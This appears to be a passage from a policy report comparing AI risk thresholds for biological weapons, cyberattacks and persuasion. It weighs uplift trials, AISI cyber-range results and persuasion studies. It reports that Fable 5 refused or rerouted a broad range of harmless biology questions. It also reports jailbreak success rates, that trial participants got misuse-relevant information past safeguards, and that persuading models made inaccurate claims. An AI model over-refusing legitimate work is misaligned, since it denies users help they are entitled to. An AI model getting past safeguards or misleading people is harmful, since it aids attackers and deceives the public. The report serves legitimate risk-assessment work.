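Several companies also have thresholds for skilled users. Microsoft's High level covers meaningful help to someone with a science education who is developing a known threat, or to an expert who is developing a new one. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it could complete the whole process without a person when connected to laboratory equipment. The Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only that low-skilled actors are important. It adds that information alone may not be enough, since a novice also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or safeguards.

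The Beijing statement does not specify how much added capability would cross its red line, or the baseline for measuring it. It covers only help with design for nuclear weapons, but for biological and chemical weapons it also covers help with violating the two conventions that ban their production and stockpiling.

Raman and colleagues would choose the baseline according to the actor. For the many potential attackers with little training, they would compare the model with the web. For trained attackers, they suggest comparing it with specialist textbooks and technical documents that are not online. A model might be much better than a web search but only slightly better than a good library, so it could be over the limit for novices and under it for specialists. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* as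 saying that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between asking a model a question and searching for the pieces. If he is right, a capable model can now beat the web baseline rather easily.

### The Berkeley rules in numbers

Uplift studies, like the hypothetical trial of novice hackers above, compare people who have the model with people who do not. Researchers usually assign volunteers to the two groups at random, so it is unlikely that one group started out more able. Ideally, the graders do not know who was in which group. In weapons studies, researchers use harmless tasks of similar difficulty or ask for a written plan.

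Raman and colleagues are the only ones of the four to say how large the difference may be. In their view, a model poses an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any stage of an attack:

- raises the probability of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the rating of a plan's accuracy, completeness or a similar quality by at least 25 points out of 100
- on other kinds of rating, takes non-experts at least halfway to expert level, provided the gain is at least 10 points

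If 20% of novices complete a stage with the internet alone and 45% complete it with the model, the gain is 25 points, so the model reaches the 25-point threshold. In another hypothetical test, novices score 50% alone and 66% with the model, while experts score 80%. The 16-point gain is below the 25-point threshold, but the novices' score with the model is above 65%, the halfway mark between novices working alone and experts.

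Whether the model is over the limit in that second test depends on what the percentages measure. If they are success rates or ratings of a plan's accuracy, the 25-point rule applies and the model is under the limit. If they are scores on a troubleshooting exam, the halfway rule applies and the model is over it. At least in cases like this one, a developer that can choose the measure can therefore determine whether its model exceeds the limit.

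Large relative gains from a very low starting probability are a bigger problem. If a model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 5%, success becomes fifty times more likely, but the gain of 4.9 percentage points is too small to trigger either rule. With 100 attempts a year, one success every ten years would become five every year. The 5% chance is also below Karnofsky's illustrative figure of 10%. A limit on expected harm, which Koessler and colleagues recommend, would cover this case, but only if someone could estimate the number of attempts. Where a single success could start a pandemic, a rule based on percentage points seems too lenient when the starting probability is very low.

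As with the other Berkeley limits, a developer may compare either the average gain or the upper end of its confidence interval with the limit. If a trial finds an average gain of 20 points with a 95% interval from 8 to 32, the model passes the 25-point rule on the average but fails on the upper end. A trial with about 107 people per group would give an interval of that width if 20% of one group and 40% of the other succeeded. At the same success rates, bringing the upper end below 25 points would take more than 600 people per group, several times as many as in any laboratory trial so far.

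### What the trials found

Two studies published in 2024 shaped the early debate. RAND had small teams plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The chatbots were public versions that often refused to help. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, the model raised accuracy by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. Even the larger gain, about 9 points out of 100, was far below the Berkeley limit. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved greatly since.

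Later computer-based trials found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 with science backgrounds and programming skills mostly did one longer task each, either with or without AI. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

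Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. Experts who used the internet but no AI had scores on four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI averaged 28%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

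Whether these results cross the limit depends on which Berkeley rule applies. The overall gain of roughly 12 points is less than half of what the 25-point rule requires. But novices who outscore experts have gone well past the halfway mark, which the Berkeley scale counts as a severe effect if they gained at least 10 points. The halfway rule seems to be the right one, because the results are exam marks, not success rates or ratings of attack plans. Under that rule, models from mid-2025 would already have been over the limit in some tests.

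Laboratory results were different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind, which the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly gave about half of them access to AI models as well as the internet. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, ranging from handling small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so the trial measured the models' capabilities, not the effectiveness of their safeguards.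 The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the group without AI (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

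This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It does make a very large effect unlikely for models of that generation used by ordinary novices. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since people with newer models, better tools or more skill could get further.

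Under the Berkeley rules, the result again depends on how strictly one reads the data. The AI group succeeded slightly less often on the core tasks, so the average effect is far below the 25-point limit. For growing cells, the gain was 13.5 points, also below the limit, but a standard approximation puts the interval for that gain at about −2 to 29 points. If growing cells counts as a relevant stage of an attack, the models stay within the limit on the average gain but exceed it at the upper end of the interval.

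Trials with experts have received less attention, though they bear directly on the state-programme tripwire. Anthropic ran two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios, for its Claude Mythos Preview model, which it released to selected organisations in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates reportedly scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully workable. If the score measures the quality of a plan, this gain of 27 percentage points exceeds the Berkeley threshold, but it would not count towards a threshold based only on novices.

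The choice of comparison can also hide an effect. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small novice trial that compared Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with another model, Kimi K3, and found no statistically significant difference. Like any trial that uses an existing model as the baseline, it does not measure how much either model helps a novice who would otherwise have only the internet.

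### When companies reached their thresholds

In May 2025, a month before the Active Site trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 did, but could not rule it out because the new model did much better in the key evaluations. The threshold concerned people with a basic science or engineering background. Anthropic later said it worried that its most advanced model might help them develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards restricted help with a narrow set of weapons-related tasks and better protected the model's weights.

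Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that when the risk is unclear, "we want to bias towards caution". He was thinking of a novice terrorist who could make a much more destructive weapon than would otherwise be possible. OpenAI and Google also added safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, the Hindustan Times reports. All three companies acted because they were unsure their models were safe, before any trial had shown that the danger was real. In practice, they therefore applied a lower threshold than the one in their frameworks.

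In little more than a year, Anthropic went from being unable to rule out that a model had crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons to judging that one had. Its policy now distinguishes CB-1, roughly the ability to help people with a basic technical background make known weapons of these kinds, from CB-2, which concerns new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in July it did the same for Claude Opus 5. When it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 later that year, it stated outright that the model had them.

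The main uncertainty now concerns CB-2, the threshold for models that can functionally replace rare experts. Anthropic considers the scarcity of these experts the main obstacle to developing new weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That seems to put the model without safeguards over the Beijing line, since the signatories forbid substantial help to anyone, even though Anthropic places it below its own higher threshold. Replacing "substantially increase" with "functionally replace rare experts" would raise the limit considerably.

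In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR objects that Anthropic relied heavily on the judgement of very few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. This is a serious weakness, because with three experts one person's opinion can change the result. It is difficult to fix, since few people are qualified to judge whether a model could replace a top weapons scientist, and even fewer are available to do the work.

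The safeguards have grown along with the capabilities. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1, and releases a more restricted version to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Fable 5 routed a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This burdens legitimate users, including biologists with harmless questions. Karnofsky wanted companies to weigh this kind of burden against the harm they prevent.

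### Written plans and laboratory skill

The most common objection to these thresholds is that written tests overstate the danger. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet a few months later, models of that generation gave novices no clear advantage in completing the core laboratory tasks. Knowing what to do is not enough, because much of biology depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and by watching others. Participants in the Active Site trial seem to have agreed, as both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

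Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, adds that an attacker has to succeed at every step in a chain. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan succeeds less than 1% of the time:

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%

Help with one step therefore changes little. If a model raises the chance of success at a single step from 50% to 75%, the attacker's overall chance rises only to about 1.2%. The model still meets the Berkeley threshold, because the 25-point rule applies to each stage separately. On this view, the rule is too strict because it treats a model as intolerable even when the model barely changes the chance of an attack.

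The same arithmetic is less reassuring if a model helps with every step. If the chance of success at each of the seven steps rises to 75%, the overall chance is about 13%, or 17 times as high as before. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a model that is good at planning and poor at everything else. In the steps that the Active Site researchers tracked, even the models of 2025 seemed to give some help with most parts of the work, though the effects were small and uncertain.

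There is also evidence that more than a lack of hands-on skill held the novices back. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often recommended the wrong materials in the cloning task. They had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI managed it. The trial cannot show how much the wrong advice mattered, but if it mattered a lot, a more accurate model could remove that obstacle without anyone becoming more skilful.

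Automation may eventually reduce the need for manual skill as well. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. A novice is unlikely to own such a laboratory, and companies that rent them out can check their customers and refuse suspicious orders. For now, robotic laboratories therefore matter more for thresholds that cover well-resourced groups than for those that cover novices.

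The objection about skill is also weakest for those groups. A state programme already has laboratories and trained staff, but it may lack the judgement of a few exceptional scientists. Written tests come closer to measuring that judgement. Researchers have given experts written tests and novices laboratory tasks, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists, so this case remains largely open.

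## Cyberattacks

Evaluators can test for dangerous cyber skills more directly than for weapons skills, because a model can attempt the harmful task itself on an isolated network. They still have to decide which result would be intolerable, and the proposals differ on that.

| Proposal | Who attacks | What crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | The AI system on its own | The ability to cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm |
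| Karnofsky, generalised operations | A moderately resourced state programme using the model | Remote technical capabilities on a par with the top intelligence services |
| Karnofsky, vulnerabilities | Anyone | A dramatic acceleration in the discovery of new, high-value software flaws or ways to exploit them |
| Raman and colleagues | Anyone | Attacks that are novel or sophisticated, outpace defence or reach newly exposed targets |

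A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists yet.

A model that finds zero-days faster than any human team but cannot carry out a whole attack would reach Karnofsky's tripwire for vulnerabilities. It would not cross the Beijing red line, because a person would have to use what it found. Another model might know only old flaws but break into hundreds of badly defended small firms and demand ransoms without human help. That would cross the Beijing red line, but the model would reach neither of Karnofsky's tripwires, since it discovers nothing new and could not raise a state programme to the top tier.

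Many real attacks fall between human-directed and autonomous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. The Beijing signatories did not say how much human direction an attack can involve and still count as autonomous.

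### Repair, adaptation and the size of the harm

Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Karnofsky thinks a model that crosses either of his cyber tripwires might help defenders at least as much as attackers, though perhaps not in the short run. He suggests that a developer intensively assess how much the model would help each side before deploying it widely or building a stronger one.

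CyberScoop reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks used several advanced models defensively, scanning more than 130 of its products and publishing 26 catalogued vulnerabilities, against fewer than five in a typical month. Karnofsky's limit eval for this tripwire would test whether a new model helps vulnerability researchers find and exploit flaws much faster. The company's scan was a rough version of the discovery half of that test. It suggests at least a fivefold increase, though this may partly reflect a backlog of old flaws that the company could find only once.

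A faster rate of discovery does not by itself determine the harm. As a rough guide,

flaws attackers can use at any time ≈ flaws they discover per month × months until repair

If attackers discover 10 serious flaws a month and each takes two months to repair, about 20 are usable at any time. If AI raises discovery to 100 a month but cuts the repair time to six days, the number stays at about 20. If the repair time falls only to a month, the number rises to 100. Karnofsky's tripwire measures only the rate of discovery. The Berkeley condition about outpacing defence covers both discovery and repair, so it tracks the harm more closely, but testing a model does not show its developer how fast hospitals install patches.

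Estimates of the damage are also less alarming than for weapons. Karnofsky's most expensive example is the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage and barely reaches the lower of his two figures for a catastrophe. When he wrote in 2024, annual damage from major attacks seemed to be falling. He thinks it could plausibly rise to tens of billions of dollars a year if such attacks became far more common and defenders could not compensate. The damage from espionage is harder to estimate in dollars. For example, he cites the theft of US government personnel records, which did its worst damage to covert operations in China. He concludes that the case for very high damage is "probably not as strong" as for some other risks on his list.

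The speed of patching is also why the Berkeley team would set firm limits for weapons first. But a patch helps only where someone installs it. Some old systems can no longer receive patches, and water and power plants cannot always stop for an update.

### What the Berkeley team found in company thresholds

In their 2026 study, Jackson and colleagues reviewed the cyber thresholds of companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. They found five common weaknesses:

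- Many thresholds concentrate on spectacular new attacks and may miss gradual improvements in ordinary ones.
- They treat a model as risky above a cut-off and safe below it, with no probabilities in between.
- They depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significant" that nobody has defined.
- They often compare a new model with other AI models instead of with people who have no AI.
- They do not make clear what is under assessment, for example whether the user is a novice or an expert.

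Some companies use numerical thresholds. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Meta asks whether a model can find and exploit flaws that would take human experts a month or more to discover. OpenAI once proposed classifying a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks, but later dropped the figure for reasons Jackson and colleagues do not know.

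Part of the first criticism is now out of date. The study's example of an overly speculative threat was Meta's scenario of an AI breaking into a fully patched, well-protected company network from start to finish. The study called this low-probability in January 2026, but by December two models had done something close to it in a government test. The rest of the criticism still holds, since a company that watches only for such attacks could overlook a surge in fraud.

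### Bayesian networks and the phishing case

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing the cut-offs with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Each node represents a factor that affects the risk, such as how convincingly a model writes, and has a few possible states. An arrow between two nodes means the state of one changes the probabilities of the other's states. Analysts take the starting probabilities from incident data, test results and expert judgement, and recalculate the whole network when new evidence arrives.

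The study's worked example is phishing, in which an attacker sends messages that seem to come from a trusted source to obtain passwords or money. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, which the study cites, 54% of recipients clicked a link in messages that AI had researched and written. This was about the same as for messages written by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of phishing messages and raised no false alarms. A network therefore needs nodes for AI's help to both attackers and defenders. The study's illustrative diagram links the chance that an employee opens a malicious email to factors including the model's command of language and the firm's email filters.

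A smaller network with invented numbers shows the method. Suppose a regulator decides that a phishing message written by a new model must have at most a 10% chance of obtaining a password.

| The model writes like … | Message passes the filter | Employee then gives up a password | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| an expert | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| an ordinary scammer | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Before any test, experts think there is a 30% chance that the model writes like an expert. The overall chance of success is therefore

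0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%

which is under the limit. Evaluators then give the model a writing test that an expert-level model passes 90% of the time and an ordinary one 20% of the time. The model passes, so the probability that it is expert-level rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

and the chance of success becomes

0.66 × 20% + 0.34 × 1% ≈ 13.5%

The model is now over the limit. If firms install better filters that stop 90% of expert messages, the figure drops to about 3.6%, although the model has not changed. Analysts can also reason backwards from an attack. If one using the untested model had succeeded, they would have raised the probability that the model was expert-level from 30% to about 90%.

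The verdict can depend heavily on the panel's starting guess. A panel that started at 10% instead of 30% would reach about 7% after the same test and let the model pass. More evidence reduces the disagreement. If the model passed a second, independent test of the same quality, the panels would reach about 14% and 18%, both over the limit.

The hardest figures to obtain would be the 90% and 20% that connect the test to the real ability. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. They also warn that yes-or-no nodes leave out partial successes, that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports, and that a network goes out of date unless someone maintains it. The calculation also cannot supply the 10% limit, which society has to choose.

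The method is still better than a phrase like "meaningful uplift", because people who disagree can see which number they disagree about. It will probably work best for common attacks, which have plenty of data, though these are not usually the attacks that worry Karnofsky. For example, the FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and similar deception in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, although that figure probably misses much of the damage from larger attacks that begin with a phishing message.

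### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations, including Palo Alto Networks, so that they could secure their software.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on simulated company networks. The model was the first to complete an attack on one of them, The Last Ones. AISI concluded that it could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had gained access to the network. The model got stuck on another simulation, and both simulations lacked some of the protections of real networks.

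Mythos Preview had probably crossed the Beijing line, because the signatories set no minimum standard for the victim's defences and an autonomous attack on a weakly defended firm can easily cause serious losses. It is less clear whether the model reached Karnofsky's tripwire for vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks found far more flaws than usual, but it used several models, so its count doesn't show how much Mythos Preview contributed.

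Other measurements also showed rapid progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or almost tripled each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

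### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026, and in September it rated Astra as Critical. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

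Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit-writing. Because it might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two zero-days during that test. In expert-led assessments, it also discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI seems to have leaned, rightly, towards overestimating what the model could do against other systems.

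In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. Under the two-stage method, Astra had crossed the capability threshold, but the company judged that safeguards made the residual risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation during development, encryption of saved versions of the model and monitoring whenever outside users let it operate tools. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later.

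Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and separate filters and account monitoring may stop an attacker the model does not refuse. But the refusal rate alone is weak evidence of whether OpenAI has minimised the risk "sufficiently", the word its framework uses.

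### The Zero Energy test

The strongest evidence came on 1 December, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build and, unlike earlier tests, has no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

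The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. They received this goal and no hints.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs may not always succeed, since a true success rate of 78% would produce that result about one time in 20. But even 78% would be very high for a task that the previous model never completed, and the cost would be trivial for any criminal group.

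Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also disabled one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, though they still had no login details. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services.

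The test may have understated the risk in some ways. AISI did not try to find the models' upper limit, and it noted that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their performance. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the simulation may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

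### Which lines the Astra models crossed

Without safeguards, the Astra models appear to cross the Beijing red line. They can take control of a well-protected network on their own, and stealing a company's research could cause serious financial loss. If the line applies to the system as released to the public, whether the models cross it depends on how well the safeguards work, which AISI did not test here.

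The evidence also suggests that the models have reached Karnofsky's tripwire for vulnerabilities, since GPT-6 Astra found and exploited new flaws in some of the most carefully defended software. It is unclear whether they have reached his tripwire for state programmes. The limit eval for that tripwire would have staff from a mid-level programme use the model to attempt attacks as difficult as those of the top services, against consenting partners. AISI did not measure how much the models help human attackers, and the unsolved Elite challenges suggest that the models still could not do some expert work in September. Under Karnofsky's rule, however, a developer should apply the safeguards when a model gets close to the tripwire.

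Of the three Berkeley conditions, the one on novel or sophisticated attacks is the most clearly met. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in earlier tests. A network that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to defeat in any attempt has also become a newly exposed target, at least when it has no security team. It is harder to tell whether attacks now outpace defence, because nobody was defending in the tests. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC learned of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. That is a worrying sign, though victims may also have become better at recognising and reporting such attacks.

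AISI's findings support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The findings are most relevant to the second way a model can qualify for that rating, which is to carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given a broad goal.

Nobody treated these results as breaching an outright prohibition. Anthropic restricted its model to selected organisations, while OpenAI delayed its release, strengthened the safeguards and then sold access. Both responses give defenders some time, but perhaps not much. A comparison on AISI's blog found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. At that lag, open models as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. AISI has cautioned that the lag may not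 hold for the latest jumps in capability, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports an official British warning that comparable abilities may reach open models in 2027.

The NCSC has therefore focused on defenders. It told organisations to review any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and disconnect old systems they cannot patch or monitor. Haigh acknowledged that this advice was not new but said it had become more urgent.

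## Persuasion and manipulation

The proposals disagree more about persuasion than about any other danger. The Beijing signatories drew a red line at AI that misleads its designers or regulators, but not at AI that sways the public. The Frontier Model Forum does not include persuasion in the three areas its members agree on, though it says more areas may be added later. Karnofsky makes persuasion one of his six tripwires and measures it by cost. Raman and colleagues also include it, but their thresholds concern fraud, impersonation and dangerous misinformation rather than influence on votes.

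Persuasion is harder to limit than weapons advice because most of it is legitimate. Charities, health services and political campaigns try to change people's minds, and a model that helps them do this well can help a fraudster equally well. A threshold can limit either how persuasive a model may be or what people may use it for.

### The cost of changing a mind

A model reaches Karnofsky's tripwire if it dramatically increases the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, for example the number of votes changed per dollar of campaign spending. To test for this, persuasion experts would build the best AI-based campaign they could, and researchers would compare its cost per changed vote with that of television advertising or canvassing. Karnofsky chose this measure partly because it is concrete. Few evaluation plans connect the many other worries about manipulation to a particular risk.

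Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and Kalla had commented on Karnofsky's discussion of persuasion. In the first experiment, 5,198 people each either talked to a chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained a month later. In the second experiment, with a newer model and three issues, the chatbot did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

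Chen and colleagues then divided the price of reaching one person by the share of people persuaded:

advertisement: $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

chatbot: $2.39 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $48 per persuaded voter

The 5 cents is roughly what campaigns paid to show one person a YouTube advertisement in the 2024 election. Real advertisements get less attention than videos in a survey, so Chen and colleagues counted only a hundredth of the 5-point effect. Most of the $2.39 goes to paying someone on a survey site to talk to the chatbot. Recruiting people through advertisements on Meta's platforms raised the cost to $53 to $74 per persuaded voter.

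A tenfold improvement on advertising would cut the cost of persuading one person from $100 to $10, so a campaign with $10 million could persuade a million people instead of 100,000. At best, the chatbots cost about half as much as advertising per person persuaded. To reach $10, a campaign would have to spend only 50 cents to get each person to talk to a chatbot, or persuade 24 of every 100 instead of five.

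Only about 5 cents of the cost of each conversation went to running the model. If people were already using the chatbot for other reasons, and responded as the survey volunteers did, each persuaded voter would cost about $1, a hundredfold improvement with a model from 2024. Whether a model reaches the tripwire therefore depends heavily on who controls an audience, which testing the model alone cannot show.

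The advertising baseline is also very uncertain. The figure of one-hundredth was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts whom Chen and colleagues asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, advertising costs about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot is nearly seven times as expensive. A regulator would have to settle on a baseline before applying a tenfold threshold. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the chatbot would work as well outside the survey as in it. Their experiments measured views on policies, so the figures fit a ballot measure better than a contest between candidates.

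### What the larger trials found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) studied what makes a model persuasive once people are talking to it. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, each instructed to argue for a given position. The conversations shifted participants' agreement by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

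Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in training computation added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, and models were generally most persuasive when they made many checkable claims.

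However, when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first, but that about 30% of the claims it produced would be inaccurate. Lying did not seem to explain this effect, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

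Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which may be the most important result for thresholds. They trained another model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. A compute threshold would miss such a model, and a developer that tested it only as released would underestimate how persuasive it could become.

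*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people. The 56 debaters in the study had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points, compared with a neutral chat |
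|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost to the AI, and none of the 318 estimates for individual people exceeded its average. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person. It normally sent nearly 300 words at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 under these limits.

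In a separate experiment with real money, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

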